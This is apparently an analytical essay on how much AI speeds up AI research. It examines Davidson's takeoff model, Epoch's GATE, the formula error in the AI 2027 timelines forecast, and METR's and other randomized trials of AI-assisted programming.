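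Suppose full automation is ten orders of magnitude away, and people alone would cover half an order of magnitude a year. AI gives no help until it can do 20% of the tasks, and then cuts the time needed to 40% of what people alone would take, as in the simple calculation above. If the gap between 20% and full automation is four orders of magnitude, the first six take 12 years and the gap takes 3.2, for a total of 15.2 years. If the gap is seven, the first three take 6 years and the gap takes 5.6, for a total of 11.6 years. The wider gap takes 2.4 years longer to cross, but full automation arrives 3.6 years sooner.

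If the reviewer was right that Davidson's gap was too small, widening it would bring his date for full automation forward. But evidence for a wide gap is often also evidence that the hardest tasks need more compute than he thought. Davidson allowed for this by making the gap and the compute requirement tend to rise together in his random runs. In his comparison with Bio Anchors, the case with the widest gap also has the latest date, because full automation in that case needs 1,000 times as much compute as in his best guess.

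Davidson also tested how much each input mattered by moving it from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The bottleneck parameter ρ ranked sixth, behind the compute needed for full automation, the size of the gap, the penalty for parallel work, the returns to software research, and how much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy. This ranking is for takeoff speed, the time from 20% to 100%, and could differ for the date of full automation. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the exercise as a "superficial sensitivity analysis". The reviewer noted that an input's importance may depend on the values of the others, and suggested averaging over many settings.

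Although ρ ranks sixth, the research speedup still matters, because four of the five inputs above ρ also affect how much AI speeds up research, when it starts to help, or how long the benefit lasts.

### GATE's indirect feedback loop

Two years later, Epoch published *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy that uses Davidson's gap but treats research differently. The share of tasks AI can do stays at its starting level until effective compute reaches the bottom of the gap, then rises by the same amount with each order of magnitude until it reaches 100%. The tasks are complements, so the ones people still do limit the output of the whole economy.

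Research enters the model only as an amount of money. Software efficiency S grows at a rate of

θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is spending on software research, φ sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and θ is a constant that fits the equation to recent growth. Epoch does not track whether people or AI do the research that the money buys. Automation therefore speeds up research by a longer route: AI produces more goods and services, the economy has more to invest, and some of the investment goes to research. An imaginary planner with good foresight decides how much, so spending can also rise in anticipation of what AI will be worth.

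The default value of λ is 0.14, so extra money has a small effect. Doubling the research budget makes software improve 1.10 times as fast, and multiplying the budget by ten makes it improve 1.38 times as fast. Epoch got 0.14 by multiplying 0.4, the estimated effect of additional research labour on the chess program Stockfish, by 0.35, which accounts for how much additional labour the money buys.

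Suppose AI took over half of all software research tasks tomorrow and budgets stayed the same. Research output would at least double in Davidson's toy calculation, but software in *GATE* would keep improving at the same rate, because the model uses spending as its measure of research input. Epoch chose this measure for simplicity, and argued that it becomes more suitable as research depends less on human labour. That is reasonable for a model of the whole economy, but it makes *GATE* a poor guide to how much AI tools speed up an AI company's work.

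### Why later reruns gave earlier dates

By 2025, forecasters could check Davidson's growth assumptions against several years of data. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a rerun of his model by John Crox, who used Epoch's newer figures. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, but it had grown 10.7x a year. The largest error was in algorithms, which had become about 3x as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3x. Cotra had reached the 1.3x estimate by lowering a figure based mainly on a study of image recognition, and had said this was the part of the forecast she had researched least.

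Growth of 3.6x a year takes 18 years to cover ten orders of magnitude, while growth of 10.7x a year takes just under ten years. Correcting the growth rate therefore saves about eight years, more than the six that Davidson attributed to help from AI, without any change in how much AI speeds up research. According to the essay, self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect even by 2026, so it probably explains little of the faster growth.

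In Crox's rerun of the interactive version of the model, faster growth moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. He also reduced the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 operations, because he guessed that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. With both changes, the date moved to around 2030. Neither change increased the research output from automating a given share of tasks, although the lower compute requirement means that AI starts to help sooner.

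### Delays in putting AI to work

Davidson's dates may well have been too early for the inputs he chose. In his model, AI starts doing a task as soon as it is capable enough and there is enough compute to run it, and the people it replaces move to other tasks at once. Real organisations have to test new systems, reorganise work around them and retrain staff before AI speeds up their work.

Davidson had partly allowed for such delays by choosing a smaller gap, but the reviewer doubted that this had the same effect. Growth can speed up without limit only if the delay between making an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero. If that delay is always at least a few months, the final acceleration is limited, and no choice of gap will reproduce that limit.

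Davidson replied in the report that he didn't expect long delays in AI research or chip production, because neither involves dealing directly with customers, so there are fewer regulations to satisfy and no distrustful public to win over. He still expected the move from 20% to 100% to take about 30% longer than in his simulations, partly because of delays in using AI and in moving people to new work.

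His reply is convincing for AI companies, where the people who build the tools are among the first to use them, but less so for chip factories. It also doesn't cover the time needed to train a new model, which delays even companies that adopt AI quickly. In the simple calculation above, the second half of the gap takes only 1.2 years, so a six-month training run would take up much of it. The same delay would matter far less before AI can do 20% of the tasks, because AI speeds up research only slightly in those years.

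## How much did the AI 2027 forecast depend on the speedup?

In the AI 2027 scenario, a superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) supported that date with two models. Both estimate how many months the remaining progress would take at the 2024 pace, then shorten that time to account for AI speeding up the research. With the forecasters' median inputs, the speedup roughly halves the time it applies to. Nobody had measured most of the speedup's inputs, and a coding error made it larger than the forecasters intended.

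### Two models with the same speedup

The time horizon extension model continues METR's trend. It starts from the 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that METR measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the horizon doubles every 4.5 months in the median case. Lifland's median guess was that an SC would need a horizon of ten working years on METR's kind of task, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16.3 doublings, or 73 months. Lifland added 4 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, for a total of 77.

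He also gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, even without AI helping researchers. He reasoned that long tasks draw on the same planning skills, so going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks might be easier than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. If each doubling does take 10% less time, the total falls from 77 months to 41. The model applies the research speedup on top of this "superexponential" growth.

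The benchmarks and gaps model starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. The forecasters guessed when AI would match the best humans working for eight hours on each task, which they called saturating the benchmark. They then guessed how long it would take to close each of the gaps between that and real work at an AI company, which involves huge codebases, vague instructions and interacting projects. Lifland's median guesses for these gaps add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress. He trusted this model more than the other.

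The speedup works the same way in both. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more compute, and that AI help would speed up only the algorithmic half. If algorithmic progress is 3x as fast, each calendar month covers two months of the remaining progress.

With Lifland's settings, the median date for a superhuman coder (SC) was August 2027 in the time horizon model and December 2028 in the benchmarks and gaps model. Both of Jurkovic's medians were in 2027. Their overall forecasts were later, at 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

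### A starting value of 1.1x

Jurkovic guessed that AI researchers' use of the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, and Lifland roughly agreed. The geometric midpoint of that range is 9.5%, which gives a starting value of about 1.1x. They guessed that the speedup would be 5% to 60% when AI saturates RE-Bench, because Jurkovic expected those agents to be about twice as useful as the tools of 2024. Both ranges are for software R&D uplift, so they already account for limited compute. In one of Lifland and Jurkovic's examples, AI makes researchers 50% more productive but algorithmic progress only 15% faster.

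The AI Futures Project also had a small survey. In an online discussion soon after AI 2027 came out, Lifland said that four researchers at frontier AI companies, surveyed in late 2024, had put the speedup for their whole company at about 1.1x to 1.2x. He then listed five answers, most from November 2024 and the last from March 2025: 1.05–1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x. The lowest came from someone who no longer worked at a frontier company.

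The survey was only loosely connected to the forecast. The AI 2027 website showed a speedup for each stage of the scenario, starting at 1.05x in December 2024 and reaching 1.13x in April 2025, both below the survey's median of 1.2x. Lifland recalled that the team had probably made those estimates mostly on its own and used the survey as a rough check. He gave two reasons for the lower estimates. The survey compared current research with research using no AI from after 2022, while he believed the website's baseline also included tools from 2023. He also thought that researchers tend to overstate how much AI speeds up progress when they base their estimate on how much faster they work, and at least two respondents seemed to have confused faster work with faster progress.

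These corrections are sensible, but they matter when the speedups are so small, because 1.2x is four times as large a gain as 1.05x. The survey had five answers, and nobody had fixed the adjustment in advance, so it could support almost any starting value from 1.05x to 1.3x.

One participant in the discussion thought the true figure was closer to 2x, citing a researcher who reported getting 2 to 10 times as much done, the head of an engineering company who said engineering was no longer a bottleneck, and someone at a leading AI company who credited AI help for the recent acceleration in METR's time horizons. Lifland replied that the question was about progress rather than labour, and he attributed the acceleration mainly to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But he agreed that a new survey would probably give a median of at least 1.33x.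 That was slightly more than the website showed for December 2025, so by this measure AI was already more than half a year ahead of the scenario.

### A guess about superhuman coders

Lifland and Jurkovic also had to estimate how much a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress. Jurkovic's median was 5.5x, with an 80% range of 2x to 20x. Lifland's was 8.5x, with a range of 2.5x to 40x.

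No survey or experiment could measure the effect of a superhuman coder (SC), because none existed, so the AI 2027 forecast drew on the companion takeoff forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland. They suppose that an SC makes coding about 100x as fast, then consider what a company could do with so much code when its supply of chips is fixed.

| Effect of very fast coding | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| The company can concentrate its chips on its best project | 1.5–3x |
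| Researchers find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2–2x |
| Fewer bugs and earlier stopping waste less compute | 1.2–2x |
| Experiments can test more things at once | 1.1–1.5x |
| Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8–1x |

The largest factor comes from how companies share out their chips. While one team writes code, its chips would sit idle, so the company gives them to another team. If writing the code takes almost no time, the most important team can keep all the chips busy by starting each experiment as soon as the last one ends.

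Multiplying the factors gives 5.8x, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5x, which they called just a guess. They had reason to distrust the method, because extending it to the next milestone, an AI that does the whole job of the best AI researcher, gave 417x. They thought this was too high and chose 25x instead, relying mostly on small surveys of researchers. Factors that each look reasonable can easily multiply to an unreasonable total, especially when several of them describe overlapping ways to save compute.

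### The error between the two ends

The forecasters had a value for today and a value for SC, but they also needed one for every point in between. Lifland's intuition was that going from a 1% gain to a 2% gain is about as hard as going from 50% to 100%. The gain above 1x should therefore grow by a constant factor for each step of progress. With a starting value of 1.1x and a final value of 8.5x, the gain rises from 0.1 to 7.5, so the speedup at a fraction f of the way is

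1 + 0.1 × 75^f

Halfway, this gives 1.87x. The published code left out the step of subtracting one and adding it back, and used

1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^f

which gives 3.06x.

| Share of the distance covered | Intended speedup | Speedup in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10x | 1.10x |
| 25% | 1.29x | 1.83x |
| 50% | 1.87x | 3.06x |
| 75% | 3.55x | 5.10x |
| 100% | 8.50x | 8.50x |

The two formulas give the same values at both ends, so checking the code against the forecasters' estimates would not have revealed the error. A quarter of the way to a superhuman coder (SC), the code added almost three times the intended gain.

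Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) found in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that fixing the error moved the time horizon model's median about nine months later. A simple calculation gives a similar delay of about eight months. They put the model's median requirement at roughly 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace. If only the algorithmic half of progress speeds up, that progress takes 31 months with the formula in the code and 39 with the intended one.

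The same calculation can compare how much the guesses at each end matter. The table uses the intended formula and leaves out every other complication.

| Speedup today | Speedup at SC | Months to cover 60 months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60 |
| 1.03x | 8.5x | 43 |
| 1.1x | 8.5x | 39 |
| 1.3x | 8.5x | 34 |
| 2x | 8.5x | 26 |
| 1.1x | 2.5x | 49 |
| 1.1x | 5.5x | 42 |
| 1.1x | 40x | 30 |

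Jurkovic and Lifland's disagreement over the speedup at SC, 5.5x against 8.5x, changes the forecast here by only three months. Raising today's speedup from 1.1x to 2x, as the participant in the discussion suggested, brings the forecast date forward by 13 months. Today's value matters more because raising it increases the speedup almost all the way to SC, whereas the much larger final speedup applies only near the end, when little work remains. This result depends on Lifland's formula, which he based on intuition.

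### How titotal found the problem

In June 2025, a pseudonymous physicist called titotal published a long critique that led to the discovery of the error. The physicist ran the model backwards, because if the formula describes how the speedup grows as AI improves, it should also give sensible values for earlier AI.

With Jurkovic's settings, the model implied that AI help had made overall progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that it had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, which would mean an even smaller gain for overall progress. The formula also produced speedups below 1x, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed research down. With Lifland's numbers and a 60-month path, the speedup falls below 1x less than three months of progress before the start and is 0.4x at 30 months before. The intended formula gives 1.01x at 30 months before and never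 goes below 1x.

titotal did not take this for a coding error. The critique treated the formula as a deliberate choice with no justification, and calculated that the speedup at SC would have to be only 1.17x for the formula to give 1x in 2022 and 1.1x in 2025. That would have removed nearly all of the speedup from the forecast. The conclusion follows only if the formula is right, which was the very thing titotal doubted.

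Lifland wrote in his first reply, also in June, that he and Kokotajlo had not had time to look closely at this part of the critique, and that the size of the effect seemed reasonable to him. By December they had found the error, and they acknowledged in their full response that they should have caught it earlier. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes.

Lifland and Kokotajlo then checked the corrected formula against estimates of how much earlier models had sped up research. The average estimate was 1.09x for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-2 set at 1x. The formula fitted the estimates reasonably well, but they all came from six people with ties to the forecast: Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars working with the AI Futures Project. The check therefore tests the formula only against the forecasters' own beliefs about the past, and Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged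 that they had no ground truth for past speedups.

They also found a smaller mistake in the baseline. The model measured progress in months at the 2024 pace, then applied the full 1.1x speedup. But by their estimates, AI was already speeding up research by 1.03x to 1.08x during 2024, so the gain since then was smaller than 10%. Starting from 1.05x instead of 1.1x would add less than three months to the 60-month example.

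titotal had a broader objection, that the model had too many parameters for the few data points available. Several quite different curves fit METR's measurements about equally well and give very different dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique, but replied that leaving an important effect out of the model would only force them to adjust for it by intuition afterwards. For the research speedup, the reply is persuasive, since leaving it out is also an assumption. It doesn't justify the particular path they chose between 1.1x and 8.5x, which affected the date more than their disagreement about the endpoint did.

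In the critique, titotal also objected to a widely shared graph from the AI 2027 team that showed time horizons rising along a steep curve. The curve did not come from the timelines model. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained in their response that they had drawn a simplified curve in which each doubling was meant to be 15% easier than the last, with no separate term for AI help. New METR results that matched the curve therefore did not test the speedup estimates.

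### What happens without the speedup

Lifland's median inputs to the time horizon model allow a rough comparison of the effects of the research speedup and the superexponential growth. The figures are months from the start of the forecast to SC, ignoring any slowdown in staff or compute growth.

| | No speedup | Intended speedup | Speedup in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes equally long | 77 | 50 | 40 |
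| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 41 | 27 | 21 |

As coded, the speedup shortens the wait by 37 months in the first row and by 20 in the second. The reduction is smaller in the second row because superexponential growth in the horizon has already shortened the wait. The speedup and superexponential growth have about equally strong effects, since either one alone cuts the wait from 77 months to about 40.

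A commenter on the forecast guessed that AI help made SC arrive about 1.5x as soon, so removing it would move Lifland's median from about the start of 2029 to about the start of 2031. The commenter then ran the code for the benchmarks and gaps model without the speedup and got March 2031. titotal made the same comparison for the original version of the model and found a larger difference, of four years.

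It is hard to give a single figure partly because the speedup interacts with other assumptions. Lifland and Jurkovic expected growth in compute to halve from 2029, and the contribution of human researchers to halve from about 2028. Without AI help, more of the work falls in those slower years. Suppose AI saturates RE-Bench at the start of 2027 and the gaps then require 42.5 months of progress. With the speedup as coded, SC arrives in early 2029, close to the published median. Without it, SC arrives in August 2032, three and a half years later. Leaving the slowdowns out of both cases reduces the difference to 21 months. The two reruns may have differed in a setting like this, but that is a guess.

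Another commenter argued that even these tests understated the role of faster research, because more of it was built into other inputs. For example, the forecasters assumed that time horizons would be doubling faster by the time AI saturated RE-Bench, and removing the explicit speedup doesn't change that assumption. Lifland doubted that this mattered much, since most of the time in the benchmarks and gaps model comes from the other gaps. His medians only partly support this, since the time horizon step takes 18 of the 42.5 months.

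Lifland published his own comparisons alongside the May 2025 revision, including charts of each model with and without the speedup, and with and without superexponential growth. He said the speedup was important in both models, and that superexponential growth mattered much more in the time horizon model than in the other. That agrees with the reruns. In June he said that without superexponential growth, SC by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, but its chance would still be above 10%.

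In titotal's comparison, removing the speedup moved the median by four years but left the most likely year, the peak of the distribution, about the same. Early arrivals come from simulations in which little work remains, so the speedup saves little time in them. It might save 10 months in a simulation with 20 months of work left, and 100 months in one with 200. titotal warned that an unchanged peak does not mean an unchanged forecast. But the year in AI 2027's title was close to its authors' most likely year, so it was less sensitive to the speedup than the medians were.

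### The May 2025 revision

A month after publication, Lifland revised both models, using suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change was to account properly for diminishing returns, which the April version had not done. The revised models calculate the amount of research labour, combine it with compute to get research effort, and apply the speedup to that effort, with diminishing returns like those in Davidson's model.

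This change alone moved the median 13 months later in the time horizon model and 8 months later in the benchmarks and gaps model. Most of the other changes in the full list were smaller.

| Change in May 2025 | Time horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns | +13 months | +8 months |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
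| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Software's share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of compute growth | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how fast doublings shorten | +1 | +1 |

The effects don't add up exactly, because Lifland estimated each from 5,000 random simulations and each estimate is accurate only to within a month or two. Together, the effects moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the benchmarks and gaps model. The most likely year moved less, from 2026 to 2027 in the first model and from 2027 to a near tie between 2027 and 2028 in the second.

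The revised models still contained the faulty formula. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo's response, correcting it as well would have put the time horizon median at November 2029, 27 months later than the original. The chance of SC by the end of 2027 would have fallen from about 55% to about 30%.

About 22 of those 27 months came from the two corrections to the speedup, 13 for diminishing returns and 9 for the coding error. Neither correction involved new evidence about how useful AI was to researchers, so the median would have moved by almost two years even if the estimates of 1.1x today and 8.5x at SC had stayed the same.

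## What did controlled trials of AI-assisted programming find?

The AI 2027 forecasters estimated, mostly by guesswork, that AI was speeding up AI research by about 1.1x in early 2025. Programming is easier to test than research as a whole, because experimenters can let people use AI on some tasks, forbid it on others and compare the times. Most early trials found that AI helped, but METR's trial of early 2025 found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had saved them time. A second METR trial gave some sign of a speedup, but METR considered the result unreliable because so many developers were unwilling to work without AI.

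### Earlier trials

The first trials mostly used short exercises or counted output. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including one in which AI cut the time to write a basic web server by 56%. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) combined trials of AI in ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, with 4,867 developers in all. Developers with access to an AI assistant that suggested code completions finished 26% more tasks (95% interval roughly 6% to 46%), but the number of finished tasks can also rise when developers split their work into smaller pieces.

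### METR's trial of early 2025

METR avoided that problem by fixing the tasks in advance. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature, averaged about 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.

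The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid developers $150 an hour. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. They mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for, and most recorded their screens.

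The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 34% longer on average with AI allowed, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder. Developers had expected them to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. After adjusting for these estimates, Becker and colleagues found that allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. That is a coding uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84x.

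The interval treats the 246 tasks as independent, although only 16 people did them. If AI helps some people much more than others, the interval understates the uncertainty about developers in general.

### Why might AI have slowed them down?

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations, using surveys, interviews and 143 hours of screen recordings that they labelled by hand. They found evidence for five:

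- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have kept using it where it cost them time.
- They already knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half of them said they often had to make major changes to its code.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as which odd-looking line kept an old feature working.

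AI slowed developers down more on tasks they considered themselves expert at. It could save a lot of time on unfamiliar work, and one developer who was new to a feature of the version-control software Git thought it had saved three hours.

The evidence weighed against six possible explanations for the slowdown. An unfamiliar editor was probably not the cause, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it. Unfinished tasks also seem an unlikely cause, since developers who completed every assigned task were 21% slower. Developers rarely used AI when it was forbidden, with three cases in 54 recordings of such tasks. The result also did not depend much on developers' own time reports, because the length of the screen recordings gave a similar slowdown.

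The evidence on the other nine possible explanations was unclear. One is that developers may have done more on each task when they had AI, in which case they could have been slower without being less productive. They did write 47% more code per hour of expected work, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were also slowed down less than the others, whereas this explanation predicts they would be slowed down more.

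Lack of practice may also explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI, but Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

### The gap between felt and measured speed

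Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. That implies a coding uplift of 1.25x, about 1.5 times the measured value of 0.84x. METR also gave 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts a detailed description of the trial and offered them money for accurate predictions. Their predictions were even further off, with average time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

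The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI affected the time they took. Some said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. With AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, checking the AI's output and waiting. Work that takes less effort may feel faster, though the trial could not establish that this caused the error.

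The 1.5 figure comes from 16 developers using the tools of early 2025, and the error could be quite different when an AI agent does a whole day's work alone, so dividing every later self-report by 1.5 would be a mistake. But these developers used AI for weeks on code they knew well and were still wrong about whether it saved them any time, so a survey respondent's confidence isn't good evidence of a speedup.

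### The second trial

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Together they did more than 800 tasks. Some of the new developers worked on smaller and newer projects. The table gives METR's (2026) estimates and the corresponding coding uplift.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
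| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect. The change since the first trial is somewhat clearer. The estimated effect of AI on task time went from 19% longer to 18% shorter, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, which would be unusual by chance alone. But this difference may not be due to the tools alone, because the pay and the choice of tasks also changed, and six of the original developers did not return.

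The new developers gained less than the returning ones, even though the first trial suggested that AI would help more on smaller and younger projects. The difference between the two groups is only about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the data suggest "material acceleration" from newer models. That conclusion is based more on interviews with developers and the likely direction of the errors than on the estimates.

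### Which way do the biases point?

More developers than before refused to take part, because the trial would have required them to do half their work without AI. They were probably the ones who expected AI to help them most. If they were right, the trial left out the developers with the largest speedups, and its average understates the speedup.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks also makes the measured speedup too low.

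Leaving out a few such tasks can make a trial's estimate much too low. Suppose they make up a fifth of a developer's work, measured by how long it would take without AI, and that AI cuts their time by 90%. Suppose AI also cuts the time for everything else by 4%, as it did for the new developers. All the work then takes 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 0.79, of the time it would take without AI. The true coding uplift is 1.27x, but a trial that excluded the withheld tasks would measure 1.04x.

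METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both kinds of selection worse by giving developers less reason to work without AI. So the refusals can't be attributed entirely to AI having become more useful. Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, leaving them out makes work without AI look faster than it was, and the estimated speedup is again too low.

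The effect of running several agents at once is harder to predict. Suppose a developer starts agents on two tasks and both finish within an hour. If she records an hour for each, she reports two hours of work when she spent one, which halves the measured speedup. If she records only the minutes she spent writing instructions, she may leave out the time lost switching between tasks, which would overstate the speedup. METR considered this problem less serious than the missing developers and tasks, but it will get worse as agents do more of the work.

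Some developers also said the quality of their finished work, including the amount of testing and documentation, differed with and without AI. METR did not report that quality was consistently higher or lower with AI, so the difference could bias the estimate either way.

METR thought its estimates were probably a lower bound for these developers. This is plausible, but it assumes that people who expect large speedups get them. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its developers expected a speedup but worked more slowly.

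### Do high expectations predict real speedups?

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalyzed the second trial's data and estimated that AI cut task times by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. Developers' expectations therefore seem to predict the time saved to some extent, but much less well than developers think.

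Even this is uncertain, since TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it gave a large difference, and did not calculate how much of that difference might be due to chance. The difference may also reflect task length rather than developers' insight, because AI can save an hour only on tasks that would take more than an hour without it.

TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest was a 25% reduction in time. To estimate what the trial had missed, TFD assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were absent, and that they resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This gave an overall reduction of about 20%, or a coding uplift of 1.25x. TFD intended this as a rough calculation that leaned towards large speedups, but it cannot capture effects larger than those in the data. If developers withheld tasks on which AI was ten times as fast,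 as one of them described, the true uplift could be well above 1.25x.

METR is considering other designs, such as shorter trials with higher pay, so that people tolerate working without AI, or trials that give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. METR listed no third developer trial among its research up to late August 2026.

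### Newer trials

The clearest recent speedup comes from a small trial on a different kind of work. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had five people try to reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers by running the original code. The participants used OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, with the GPT-5.4 model in half of the 50 attempts. Attempts without AI took 2.11 times as long.

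The true difference was probably larger, because the trial stopped every attempt at three hours. Five of the 25 attempts without AI reached that limit, and none of those with AI did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with AI, the agent did everything after a person started it, so the person could have spent most of the session on something else. The saving in human attention may have been much greater than 2.11x.

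There are also reasons to expect a smaller speedup in other settings. The participants were five of the paper's own authors, who knew when they were using AI and had no independently verified answers to check the results against. They were also working with unfamiliar code, where METR's first trial suggested that AI helps most. The time saved also doesn't account for what someone learns about the code by reproducing a result by hand.

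Bennett and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in August 2026, described in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*. They randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT services firm in India to work with no AI, a weaker AI or a stronger one, and expected about 5,000 to attend. Each person had seven hours for 14 programming tasks in an application whose code had never appeared online. The firm removed employees' existing AI tools without notice, and participants learned which tools they had only when they logged in. This should prevent the kind of selection that affected METR's second trial.

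The August registration describes the trial's design but gives no results. The results that Bennett and colleagues eventually publish will not translate directly into a coding uplift, because the trial measures how much of the work people complete in a fixed time. The trial also excludes tasks that the strongest available model solved at the first attempt, so it probably misses some of the largest gains.

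AI could also speed up coding but slow later work if the code it writes is hard to change. Borg (2025) tested this in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. Other developers then extended this code without AI, and Borg found no significant difference between code originally written with AI and code written without it. The result is reassuring for one small application, though problems in a large codebase might take years to appear.

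*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's developers, describes the results of controlled experiments as mostly but not uniformly positive. These results are hard to combine into one number because studies use different measures. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, while a typical study used only five.

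### How closely do the trials resemble work at an AI company?

The developers in METR's first trial were skilled and worked on large codebases they knew well, as many engineers at AI companies do. But AI companies also write a lot of code for experiments they may run only once. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the main part of the trial's tasks right, but left out documentation, tests or correct formatting. An open-source project would reject such code, but it might be good enough for a researcher running a single experiment. So the slowdown may not have applied to research code even in early 2025.

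The reproduction trial is closer to research, because half of its papers were about machine learning and participants had to get real experiments running. But the experiments were small, each needing less than 45 minutes of computing. The machine learning papers had also all won awards, so their code may have been better documented than most.

The developers in the trials also differ from staff at AI companies, who use AI heavily and sometimes build the tools themselves. Most of the developers in METR's first trial were new to Cursor, and the second trial probably lost the heaviest AI users, who would have been the most similar to AI company staff.

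The largest difference between these trials and work at an AI company may be how much AI people use. Typical use of Cursor in the first trial took only a few thousand tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Bennett and colleagues gave each participant who could use AI $100 of credit for each half of the day. An AI company can run many agents in parallel for hours, using models it has not released, and none of these trials tested anything like that.

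The 19% slowdown is therefore good evidence about experienced open-source maintainers in early 2025, modest evidence about AI companies at that time, and very little evidence about AI companies now. The second trial and the reproduction trial both suggest that coding uplift has since risen above one, but neither gives a reliable figure for an AI company.

### From task time to the value of the work

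Trials that time tasks measure coding uplift on the tasks that people submit. But AI changes which tasks people choose to do, and METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows how much this can matter. In one example, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, which take an hour each, and half making code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour.

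Without AI, she produces four documents and 0.8 of a code change in eight hours. With AI, she produces four of each in the same time. The work she did without AI would take 4.8 hours with it, an uplift of 1.67x. The work she does with AI would take 24 hours without it, an uplift of 3x. If the value of her work is the square root of documents times code changes, AI multiplies that value by 2.24, which is between the other two uplifts.

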